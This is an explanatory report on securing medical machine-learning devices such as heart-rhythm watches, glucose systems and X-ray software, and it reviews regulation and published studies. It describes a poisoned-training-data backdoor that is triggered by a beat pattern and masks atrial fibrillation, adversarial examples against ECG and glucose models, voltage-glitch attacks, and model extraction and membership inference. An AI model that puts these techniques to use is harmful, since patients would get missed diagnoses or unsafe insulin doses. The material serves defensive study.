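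If the manufacturer has left a programming connection open, an attacker can write new firmware or a new model to the device without any of this. Huckelberry and colleagues rate this as more severe than fault injection (6.1 compared with 5.7) because it is much easier. A manufacturer with a limited budget should close those connections first.

Most of the protection against physical faults has to come from the chip. Some microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics monitor their supply voltage for sudden changes and have error-correcting memory. Shielding around the chip also makes electromagnetic attacks harder.

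## Checking that the device runs the approved model

Shielding and closed programming connections make a model harder to alter, but the manufacturer also needs to know which model each device is running. Calling a model "verified" can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file came from the manufacturer | Digital signature | Someone stole the signing key |
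| Nobody has changed the file | Hash from a trusted source | The original file was already harmful |
| The device is running this model now | Secure boot and attestation | Someone changes the weights after the check or defeats the chip's protections |
| The model behaves safely | Testing | The tests leave out the inputs on which the model fails |

### Hashes and signatures

The clinic compares the hash of its model file with the publisher's. If both use the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. However, an attacker who has broken into the publisher's website can replace both the file and the hash.

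A digital signature links the hash to a secret that only the manufacturer has. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, and each device checks the signature with a matching public key that the factory stored on it. In RSA, a common method, the calculation with tiny numbers could be:

signature = remainder when hash^7 is divided by 33

recovered hash = remainder when signature^3 is divided by 33

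If the hash is 4, then 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16. The watch calculates 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, so the signature matches the file. If someone changes the file so that its hash is 5, the signature still gives 4, so the watch rejects the file. An attacker could work out the private key, 7, because 33 is easy to split into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody can split in practice.

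Some devices instead use a cyclic redundancy check, a short checksum that catches accidental errors, such as those caused by electrical noise. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its current guidance for manufacturers, advises against relying on these checksums for security. An attacker who edits a model can calculate a new checksum.

### Secure boot and attestation

A valid model file in storage doesn't prove that the device is using it. Secure boot addresses part of this problem. When the device starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the firmware in the same way, and the firmware checks the model. This protects the model only if the manufacturer includes it in the chain of checks, which is easy to forget when an app downloads its model separately.

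Secure boot happens only at start-up, and a watch may run for weeks without restarting. It also gives the manufacturer no information about a particular watch. Attestation provides that information to a verifier, such as the manufacturer's server:

1. The verifier sends the device a new random number.
2. A protected part of the device hashes the software and the model.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key unique to that device.
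4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

A manufacturer needs evidence about both the firmware and the model, because altered firmware could feed blank recordings to an approved model. A random number in each request for this evidence prevents malware from replaying an answer it recorded before it altered the device. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (Baciu, Braeken and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lightweight dual attestation mechanism for machine learning on small hardware.

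*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that attestation shows which software is installed on a device, but not what the device then computes. Malware could leave the approved rhythm classifier in place, ignore it and report "normal rhythm" every time. A proof of execution shows which program and model produced the output. The protected part of the device monitors one complete run of the program, then signs a record of the program, the model and the output. If the program also reads the sensor itself, the proof shows that other software on the device didn't replace the input.

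### A correctly signed backdoor

Suppose a contractor who prepares training data for the watch's manufacturer adds 400 poisoned pulse recordings. The classifier learns to output "normal rhythm" whenever a recording contains a particular sequence of short and long beats. The manufacturer tests the compressed model on 20,000 recordings, none of which contains the sequence, and then signs the model.

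If the manufacturer signs a model that already contains a backdoor, every watch will run that model and still pass the signature, hash, secure boot and attestation checks. These checks confirm only that the watch is running the manufacturer's unaltered model.

Only testing provides evidence about the model's behaviour, and that evidence is limited to inputs like the ones in the test. If a model makes no dangerous errors on 3,000 randomly chosen recordings, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, because a model with that error rate would pass with a probability of only

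(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 5%

This calculation doesn't apply to recordings with the trigger, because an attacker adds those deliberately.

Signatures and attestation are still useful after someone discovers the backdoor because they let the manufacturer identify the affected version, find the watches that run it and confirm which ones have received a replacement.

### One update to the heart-rhythm watch

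Suppose the manufacturer wants to replace version 12 of its 100-kilobyte classifier with version 13. A secure update could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer tests the final 8-bit file and writes a short manifest with the file's hash, its version number and the watch models that can use it. It signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps on a computer without a network connection.
2. The watch downloads the file and the manifest into spare storage and leaves version 12 in place.
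3. The watch checks the signature, hashes the file and compares the version number with a protected counter, which stands at 12. If the signature or hash is wrong, or the number isn't higher than 12, it deletes the download.
4. The watch restarts, and secure boot checks version 13 again before running it. If the battery dies during installation, the watch can still start with version 12.
5. The watch classifies a few stored recordings with known answers. If it gets them right, it raises the counter to 13. Otherwise, it returns to version 12.
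6. The manufacturer's server requests an attestation and records that this watch is running version 13.

The FDA recommends several of these measures, including signed version numbers, a check before the software runs, and enough spare storage and processing power for future updates. It also advises manufacturers to plan for interrupted updates.

The counter is necessary because old signatures remain valid. If version 11 had a security flaw, an attacker could send the watch a genuine copy of it, and the copy would pass the signature check. The watch would still reject it because 11 is lower than the counter's value of 13.

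The counter also stops the manufacturer from returning to version 12 if version 13 turns out to miss more cases of atrial fibrillation. The FDA advises against downgrades unless they are absolutely necessary for safety, and suggests that a manufacturer could authorize an exception by signing new metadata. A simpler solution is to release the version 12 weights again as version 14. The watch accepts the higher number, and attackers still can't install earlier versions.

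If version 13 contains a backdoor, going back to the old weights helps only if the manufacturer trained them without the poisoned recordings, so it needs a record of the data used to train each version. The manufacturer can then use attestation to track the recovery. If 940,000 of a million watches report version 14, it can concentrate on the other 60,000, though some of those may be switched off.

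### What the checks cost on a microcontroller

Kiri and colleagues built and measured a proof-of-execution system on a development board with an Arm Cortex-M33 processor. The processor includes TrustZone-M, a trusted execution environment that divides the chip into a secure area for keys and security code and a normal area for everything else. The board has 64 KB of secure working memory and 192 KB of normal working memory. Their test model, a small image network, takes up about 76 KB, so it doesn't fit in the secure memory.

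One solution is to keep the model in normal memory and have a small amount of secure code control access to it. The secure code first checks the hash of the inference program and the public part of the model, then locks the memory that holds them. To run the model, the secure code switches off interrupts so that no other software can take over, unlocks the memory, waits for the program to finish and locks the memory again.

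| Operation | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the protected model | 76.6 ms | Once per session |
| Protect one run of the model | 0.83 ms | Every run |
| Sign a proof of the result | 230.4 ms | Every result that needs a proof |
| Change who may use the model and how many times | 457 ms | Every change |
| Remove the protected model | 2.6 ms | Once per session |

One run took about 1,162 ms, and 1,161 ms in a version without the memory protection, so Kiri and colleagues report an overhead of 0.07%. They exclude the signed proof, which adds another 20%, because they assume that a comparable system would also sign its results. The comparison version also appears to check a signature on each request, which may take hundreds of milliseconds, since changing the permissions takes 457 ms and requires little more than checking one signature. The overhead is therefore probably well above 20%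 compared with an ordinary microcontroller that checks and signs nothing.

The extra memory depends partly on whether the manufacturer wants to keep the model secret. Kiri and colleagues encrypted about half of the model, so the device needed a 38.6 KB decrypted copy of that half in working memory. It could read the rest directly from flash storage. A manufacturer concerned only with tampering could leave the whole model unencrypted and avoid the copy in working memory.

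The system also reduces the amount of code that must be free of serious flaws. Running everything in the secure area would put 34,865 lines of code there, mostly from a neural network library. The new system puts 1,523 lines there, and that number stays the same if the manufacturer changes the model.

The evaluation covers code size, memory and time but not energy. The time gives a rough idea of energy use, since a processor uses more energy the longer it is active. At the board's speed, a watch that checks the heart rhythm six times a day would take about 1.4 seconds a day to sign proofs. A chest patch that checks every minute would take about 5.5 minutes a day, which could matter for a small battery.

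The patch could save energy by signing only its alerts, but an attacker could then forge "normal rhythm" results to hide atrial fibrillation. A modified design could sign results in hourly batches of 60, which would take about 5.5 seconds a day.

Huckelberry and colleagues judged trusted execution probably infeasible on microcontrollers. Results from Kiri and colleagues suggest this is too pessimistic for chips with TrustZone-M. But switching off interrupts is still a problem for some devices. A patch that takes 250 readings a second could miss almost 300 during one run unless separate hardware stores them.

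Malware on an infected device can block results even if it can't forge them, and the system can't force the device to send them. If an alert is blocked, the patient appears healthy. To detect blocking, the patch has to send signed results on a schedule, and someone has to investigate when they stop.

### What physical attacks still defeat

Kiri and colleagues assume that an attacker can read the board's flash storage but exclude other physical attacks, such as measuring power use, causing faults and modifying the hardware. The excluded attacks can undermine every check that depends on the chip.

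Secure boot checks the firmware's signature, then starts the firmware or rejects it. A well-timed voltage drop, called a voltage glitch, could make the processor skip the instruction that rejects a false signature. If the designer adds a second check, an attacker can try to skip it with a second glitch. If each glitch succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the other, the attacker would get past both checks once in 10,000 attempts on average, which would take an automated attack less than three hours at one attempt per second. Kiri and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi use multiple glitches against this kind of protection on TrustZone-M chips.

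An attacker could also extract a watch's attestation key, for example by measuring the chip's power use as it signs. The attacker could then use a laptop to impersonate the watch and report the approved version while the watch runs something else. If every watch has its own key, an extracted key can be used to impersonate only the watch it came from. The FDA recommends designs in which breaking into one device doesn't reveal the keys of others, and it advises against using serial numbers as keys.

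Attestation also can't show that the sensor is measuring a real pulse. Someone could place a flickering light under the watch, and the device would correctly report that the approved model had classified the signal.

The device can detect bits that flip in the weights after start-up by hashing the copy in memory at regular intervals. Each hash takes little time for a 100-kilobyte classifier but longer for the clinic's language model.

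### Duties and recommendations

The main rules and documents have different legal force. The table gives their status in October 2026.

| Rule or document | Status |
|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding on manufacturers that seek authorization for connected devices |
| FDA quality management regulation | Binding |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Recommendations |
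| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices, August 2025 | Recommendations for an optional procedure |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 |

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the connection requirement broadly and includes devices with a USB port that a technician uses only occasionally. The heart-rhythm watch, a Bluetooth patch and the X-ray software would probably all qualify.

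The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, including for its update servers. It must release patches on a regular, justified schedule, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. The law doesn't require hospitals to install these patches. The manufacturer must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and other software components.

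The measures for signatures, secure start-up and rollback are recommendations in the guidance, so a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law. In practice, it can't ignore them, because the FDA treats cybersecurity as part of a device's safety and effectiveness. In the FDA's example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks necessary encryption, and the agency would probably refuse clearance if the manufacturer couldn't provide adequate data on the risk. The February 2026 edition of the guidance was a limited revision. It included changes to match the new quality management regulation, according to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*.

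One example in the FDA's guidance fits machine learning poorly. The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged among those generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so manufacturers can submit less documentation for them. A retrained model with the same layers and new weights could fit this description, even though retraining on poisoned data can introduce a backdoor. The FDA does say that it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

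The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers these threats more directly. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, the FDA asks manufacturers of cyber devices to address data poisoning, model theft, model evasion (the use of adversarial examples) and data leakage, as well as overfitting, bias and performance drift.

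The draft is still not final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it from the lower-priority part of its fiscal 2026 list to the top group for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would only make recommendations. Manufacturers can already use AAMI CR515:2025, an industry document that gives detailed advice on threat models for medical machine learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

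None of this applies to the clinic's letter-drafting model if the law doesn't count it as a medical device. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI doesn't change that, because it imposes no new requirements (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*). The clinic would have to check the model file's hash on its own initiative.

### Planned changes to a model

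A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. Under the FDA's final guidance, the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

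For the heart-rhythm watch, a plan might allow retraining on new recordings if sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits. This would help the manufacturer replace a faulty model quickly. But a model with a backdoor could meet both limits, and the manufacturer could release it without another FDA review. So a good plan should also specify who may supply new recordings, how the manufacturer will check them, and which earlier version it will restore if something goes wrong.

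### European requirements

The EU Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in software development, including information security, verification and validation. They must also state the minimum security measures the software needs, such as protection against unauthorized access.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets more specific rules for high-risk AI systems, which must resist attempts by unauthorized people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software.

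The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

The AI Act also lets manufacturers make planned changes without a new assessment. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer defined it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

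### Compressed models and component lists

None of the binding rules mentions quantization or pruning, but two come close to requiring tests of the compressed model. The American quality management regulation incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative product, such as the first production units or their equivalent. The EU Medical Device Regulation requires evidence that the manufacturer validated the software "as used in the finished device". Under either rule, a manufacturer that ships a watch with an 8-bit classifier would find it hard to defend testing only the 32-bit version. Regulators could remove any doubt by asking for the hash of the file that the manufacturer tested.

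The rules differ more on training data. Section 524B requires a list of software components but doesn't mention training data or weights. It is debatable whether a downloaded neural network counts as an open-source software component. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require technical documentation that describes any pre-trained systems from other companies and the training data, including their origin and labelling. This documentation is mainly for authorities and assessors, so a hospital may not see all of it.

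A component list for a model extends the software list to cover what went into the weights. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software lists, can describe models and datasets. For the X-ray model, useful entries would include:

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Starting network | Publisher, version and hash |
| Training images | Contributing hospitals, dates, number of films, who labelled them and a hash of the dataset |
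| Training and compression tools | Names, versions and settings |
| Calibration images | Source and hash |
| Shipped file | Hash, precision, test results and signature |

If someone later finds poisoned images in a public dataset, the manufacturer can search these lists for every model that used it. The hospital can then compare the hashes of those models with the files on its workstations. The lists are only as reliable as the people who fill them in, and a hostile supplier can write a false one. A signature would identify who signed the false list but wouldn't reveal that it was false.

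## Attacks that only feed or observe the device

An attacker can leave the training data and the model alone and instead feed the device an altered input, or study its answers and power use to learn something secret. These attacks remain possible even if a watch manufacturer trains the model on clean data, signs the file and uses attestation to confirm that every watch runs it. The watch will still classify whatever signal reaches it, and someone nearby can still observe what it does.

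### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model misreads it. Researchers usually set a limit, ε, on the change to each pixel of an image or each point of a signal:

|changed value − original value| ≤ ε

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. A person would hardly notice a change of that size.

A small change can have a large effect because the attacker chooses its direction separately for every pixel. Suppose a very simple X-ray model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results and flags the film if the total is above zero. A film with a collapsed lung scores 0.2. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.031 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. The total falls by

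10,000 × 0.001 × 0.031 = 0.31

and the flag disappears. Random noise of the same size would push some pixels the right way and others the wrong way, so it would typically move the total by only about 0.003. The calculated change is about 100 times as effective.

In a real network, the attacker gets the directions from the gradient, which describes how the model's error changes when each input value changes slightly. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient. One who doesn't can estimate it by trying small changes, or can train a copy of the model and attack the copy. According to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, an attacker can also create a single pattern that fools a network when added to any input, and so doesn't need to repeat the calculation for each patient.

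### Whether rounding makes a model robust

Quantization interferes with the gradient. If a model rounds its inputs in steps of 0.1, both 0.42 and 0.43 become 0.4. An attacker who tries both sees no difference in the output and can't tell whether raising or lowering the input would help. At 0.45, the rounded value jumps from 0.4 to 0.5, and the gradient is undefined there.

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) used ten attacks to measure the effect on three image networks designed for microcontrollers. In the network for small photographs, 70% of the estimated gradient values were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits. The table shows this network's accuracy under four of the attacks. Without an attack, it was 88.3% accurate at 32 bits and 87.5% at 8 bits.

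| Attack | 32-bit model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, given examples made on the 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (tries random square patches) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary (needs only the label) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 6.6% | Not applicable | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack (combines four attacks) | 7.1% | Not applicable | 9.8% |

Rounding the model to 8 bits makes its weakness harder to find but doesn't remove it, an effect researchers call gradient masking. The Square attack left the 8-bit model with 82.3% accuracy when run on it directly, but images made by running the same attack on the 32-bit model cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 29.9%. A developer who ran only the direct attack would wrongly think the 8-bit model was robust.

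Rounding provides some protection. It erased most of DeepFool's changes because they were small. The Boundary attack still defeated the 8-bit model, but its changes were, by one measure, about seven times as large as those it needed at 32 bits, and larger changes are easier for a person or a program to notice. AutoAttack's results show that this protection is not enough against a strong attack.

### Attacking a copy of the model

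The examples in the last column of the table require the 32-bit model, which a watch maker would normally keep private. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested attacks by someone who has neither version of the model. This attacker has temporary access to the device, can feed it digital images in place of the camera's, and sees only the label it outputs.

The researchers used the device's answers to 50,000 images to train a copy, which agreed with the original on about 83% of images. They then made adversarial examples on the copy, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When they gave these to the original, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. Collecting the answers took 0.5 to 3.4 hours, depending on the chip.

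The copy was less faithful than the 83% figure suggests. The original was right on about 84% of images and the copy on about 83%, so both would be right on about 70% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers also queried the original with its own training images, though without the labels. An attacker would find it harder to get a watch maker's pulse recordings, although public collections of ECGs and chest X-rays could serve as substitutes.

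*Breaking TinyML* concludes that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware, but its results at full precision don't support this. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost.

| Task and attack | 8-bit model | 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, repeated steps | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Small photographs, single step | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Is a person in view? Repeated steps | 10.4 | 12.1 |
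| Is a person in view? Single step | 12.7 | 11.0 |

The largest loss was 47.3 points for the 8-bit model and 44.6 for the 32-bit model. The researchers used 1,000 test images, so this 2.7-point gap could be due to chance, and the 32-bit model lost more in one of the four comparisons. They also write that the examples transferred "equally well" to both versions.

Their argument depends on a comparison with other attacks. At 32 bits, one version of the Square attack lowers the photograph network's accuracy by 82.2 points, so attacking through a copy looks weak. At 8 bits, the Square attack lowers accuracy by only 5.2 points, so attacking through a copy looks strong. This shows that rounding hinders the Square attack, not that it creates a new weakness. The comparison is also uneven, because the Square results come from Costa and Pinto, who limited that attack to changes about a third as large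 as those in the copy attack.

The attack did much less damage to the network that detects people, more likely because the copies were poor than because the network has only two possible answers. The copies were only 70% to 72% accurate on this task, while the original was 86% accurate. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that having only two possible answers makes a model harder to fool, which would be good news for a heart-rhythm classifier. But when Costa and Pinto used AutoAttack on a similar network for the same task, accuracy fell to 2.2% at 8 bits.

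Based on the two studies together, developers should test an 8-bit model with adversarial examples made on its 32-bit version, which they already have. Testing it only with examples made on the 8-bit version could make it look much safer than it is.

### Altered heart signals

In the best-known medical experiment, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network like the one in *SoK*, trained on the same public ECG recordings. Standard attacks left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce, so the researchers smoothed the changes by averaging each one with its neighbours. The smoothed attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the new answer was "normal".

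Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and, on average, judged that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. They could tell an altered recording from an original 62% of the time for smoothed changes and 95% of the time for unsmoothed ones.

The attacker in this experiment had full access to the network and edited the digital recording. The result also depends on a classifier that reads the full shape of the ECG, whereas Samsung's watch classifies the intervals between beats. Han and colleagues suggest that people are harder to fool because they rely on such coarse features, and that networks could be more robust if they did the same.

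*SCAR* (2025) argues that imperceptible noise is clinically irrelevant because a cardiologist would recognise it as unnatural jitter and filter it out. It proposes stress-testing models with forgeries that look like plausible heartbeats. The argument is sound for a hospital where a cardiologist reads every trace, though smoothed changes were much harder to spot in the earlier experiment. The argument doesn't apply to a watch that automatically determines whether to notify the wearer, because no cardiologist sees the recording if the watch sends no alert.

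Some monitors also adjust themselves after installation, using feedback on earlier results. *ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack that changes the order of events in an adaptive ECG monitor. It recommends testing how such monitors respond to delayed or reordered feedback as well as to altered signals. Signing each message with a timestamp and sequence number would make reordering easier to detect.

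### Altered glucose readings

A wrong glucose reading can do harm more directly, because a system may use it to recommend a dose of insulin. According to *GlucOS* (2024), the most serious danger is an overdose, which causes low blood glucose, and nobody can remove insulin from the body once a pump has delivered it.

*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which a sensor sends a reading to a phone over Bluetooth about every five minutes. A neural network predicts the patient's future glucose, and an app recommends a dose, which the patient approves. The attacker intercepts the readings and raises them so that the network predicts high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low. An earlier study, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), describes the same strategy.

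The success rate varied widely between patients. When the true level was normal, the attack made the network predict a high one in 67.4% to 100% of attempts on fasting patients, and in 44.2% to 97.9% of attempts after meals.

The changes are substantial. The altered readings lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal, all above the normal range. A doctor given these readings would also predict high glucose, so the attack is weak evidence of a flaw specific to neural networks. The main weakness is that the phone accepts false readings. Elnawawy and colleagues note that many sensors send glucose values unencrypted. A sensor that encrypted and authenticated each reading would block this route, whatever software made the prediction.

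The experiment was a simulation on the records of 12 patients. The researchers used a published prediction algorithm because commercial ones are often secret.

### Who could alter a signal, and why

Changing a number in a file is much easier than changing a signal on a patient's body. The table lists who could plausibly do either.

| Person | What they could change | Possible motive | What would hinder them |
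|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer | The pulse that the sensor sees, for example by lending someone the watch | An insurance claim or a place in a clinical trial | A supervised measurement |
| Someone within Bluetooth range | Readings on the way to the phone | To harm the patient | Encryption and authentication |
| The maker of a malicious app | Readings on a phone that the app has taken over | Extortion | Isolating the medical app |
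| Someone who prepares the patient's food | The patient's real glucose level | To harm the patient | Limits on the insulin dose |
| A hospital employee or intruder | Images in the archive | Fraud or sabotage | Access controls and signed images |

Han and colleagues mention insurance claims and biased clinical trials as possible motives, and they also mention attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators. *GlucOS* considers an attacker who serves a patient carefully calculated amounts of carbohydrate, for instance in a restaurant. Authentication wouldn't help because the sensor would report the patient's true glucose level.

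Most of these attackers have easier options than an adversarial example. Someone who can unlock a patient's phone can switch off the watch's notifications, and an intruder in the image archive could swap the names on two X-rays. An adversarial example is more useful to an attacker who needs a person to look at the altered input and find nothing wrong, as in a fraudulent insurance claim. That attacker may well be the patient, who has unlimited access to the sensor and whom the device maker usually treats as the person to protect.

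### Telling an attack from sensor noise

A loose strap or a moving arm can ruin a recording, and this kind of ordinary interference is likely to be a far more common problem than deliberate attacks. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* describes noise as an established cause of errors in ECG interpretation by both clinicians and software.

Repeating a measurement protects against noise better than against an attack. Under Apple's five-out-of-six rule, noise or an attack must make the watch misread at least five of six normal sequences to cause a false alert, but only two of six irregular ones to prevent a true alert. The table compares noise that makes the watch misread 10% of sequences with an attack that succeeds on 74%, the rate in the ECG experiment. The comparison assumes that sequences are independent and that the attack would work as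 well on a watch as it did in the experiment, which favors the attacker.

| Cause | Chance of a false alert | Chance of a missed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 10% of sequences | 0.006% | 11% |
| Attack, 74% of sequences | 51% | 99% |

The rule almost eliminates false alerts from noise, but it makes an alert easier to suppress. A missed alert is also harder to investigate, because even watches that work properly miss many cases.

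An investigator who has the raw signal can look for clues that an error came from an attack rather than noise. Noise usually comes with movement or poor sensor contact and causes various errors, while an attack may repeatedly produce the same wrong answer from a signal that looks clean. The best check is an independent measurement, such as an ECG from another device or a finger-prick glucose test.

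### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data, so the finished model needs no more memory or computing time than before.

Costa and Pinto tested several versions, and the table shows the results for the standard one on 8-bit networks. They made the adversarial examples on the 32-bit versions of these networks, using two strong attacks, AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner (C&W).

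| Task | Clean images, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after | C&W, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 87.5% → 81.8% | 9.8% → 73.2% | 5.6% → 18.0% |
| Is a person in view? | 91.0% → 78.5% | 2.2% → 81.4% | 3.3% → 42.6% |
| Coffee plant diseases | 97.0% → 96.0% | 9.5% → 76.9% | 3.3% → 29.5% |

Adversarial training worked well against AutoAttack. The person detector did better under attack than on clean images, presumably because the two tests used different samples. C&W still made most of the networks' answers wrong, but its changes to the inputs were about twice as large as before the training, which makes the attack harder to hide.

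Defending against the attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 12.5 percentage points. Even the smallest loss would matter for a watch. If a million wearers don't have atrial fibrillation and the specificity falls from 98.8% to 97.8%, another 10,000 of them will get a false alert. The manufacturer would definitely cause harm to prevent an attack that may never happen. The trade-off is better for software that reads insurance claims, because someone has a financial reason to attack it.

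A developer can choose a defence at full precision and expect it to still work after compression. In these experiments, every defence that protected a 32-bit network also protected its 8-bit version. Some defences appeared to work only on the 8-bit version, because some of the 8-bit networks' apparent strength came from rounding.

The main alternative is to clean the input before it reaches the model. Costa and Pinto found that this removed small changes very well but failed as the changes grew. One of the two methods they tested reduces the number of colours and smooths the image, which takes little computing power. In a medical image, smoothing could also remove a faint sign of disease.

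### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check tests whether a signal could have come from a living patient. The simplest version rejects values outside a fixed range, such as a glucose reading of 900. The attack on glucose readings passes this check by design, since it never exceeds 499, the highest value in the patients' records. A check on the rate of change would catch a jump from 90 to 250 in five minutes, but not an attacker who raises the readings gradually. Both checks need only a few lines of code, so even a microcontroller can run them.

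Elnawawy and colleagues tested three anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal readings look like and flag the rest. They first sorted the 12 patients by how easily the attack worked on them. Training the detectors only on data from the three most resistant patients increased the share of attacks caught by up to 27.5%, compared with training on data from all 12. One detector produced the same results with 75% less data. The resistant patients mostly had steadier glucose, which probably made normal readings easier for the detectors to learn.

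The better training group had only three patients, so the result needs confirming on a larger group. A detector that learns from people with steady glucose might also flag genuine readings from people whose glucose varies a lot, who may need the system most. The researchers used only one attack method, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knew about them and adjusted the readings to evade them.

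A limit on the output is often more dependable than a check on the input. If the pump won't deliver more than a set amount of insulin in an hour, an attacker who fools both the detector and the network still can't exceed that amount. A doctor can set the limit for each patient without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Copying a model through its answers or power use

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its outputs or from physical measurements. *Breaking TinyML* uses the first method, with 50,000 queries. An attacker would use model extraction only if the device's memory is protected, because reading the weights directly is quicker and gives an exact copy.

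Limiting the number of answers slows this method. Kiri and colleagues built a system that lets a model's provider decide how many times a customer may run the model. A patch that gives one answer a minute would need about 35 days to answer 50,000 queries. A watch that gives six answers a day would need about 23 years, though an attacker who bought 100 watches could finish in about 83 days. The limit has to apply to the chip itself, because an attacker who replaces the sensor can supply inputs much faster than a heart would. For a patient's own device, a limit on the rate of answers is more suitable than a limit on the total, which would be unsafe because the device must keep working.

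The second method works because a chip's power use depends on the numbers it processes. Changing a stored 0 to 127, which is 01111111 in binary, flips seven bits, while changing it to 64, or 01000000, flips only one. The difference in power is tiny, but repeated measurements can reveal it. Electromagnetic emissions carry similar information, and an attacker can sometimes measure them without touching the circuit.

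*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that used physical measurements to recover network designs, weights and even private inputs, which could include a patient's ECG, from several kinds of chip, including microcontrollers. For most patients, however, someone who can attach measuring equipment to their device could also add their own sensor to it or read the results from the screen. The manufacturer has more to lose, because a laboratory that buys one watch could copy the model that all the manufacturer's customers use.

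### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. This can reveal a diagnosis. If a company trained a model only on people with a rare heart condition, anyone who learns that a colleague's ECG was in the training data also learns that the colleague has the condition.

The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. A network might assign 99% confidence to its answer for a recording from its training data but only 80% for a similar new one. The attacker trains several models on other data, compares their outputs on examples they were and weren't trained on, and looks for the same difference in the target model. Returning only a label, without the percentages, removes much of this information.

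Sanjaya and Mishra showed that an attacker may not even need the label. They measured the power use of two microcontrollers running small image networks. One network had about 43,000 weights, less than half as many as the heart-rhythm classifier, and the table shows its results on one of the microcontrollers. Each of the last three columns gives the attack's AUROC for an attacker who sees different information, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

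| Images | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | All probabilities | Label only | Power use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 92.2% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clothing | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs (CINIC10) | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

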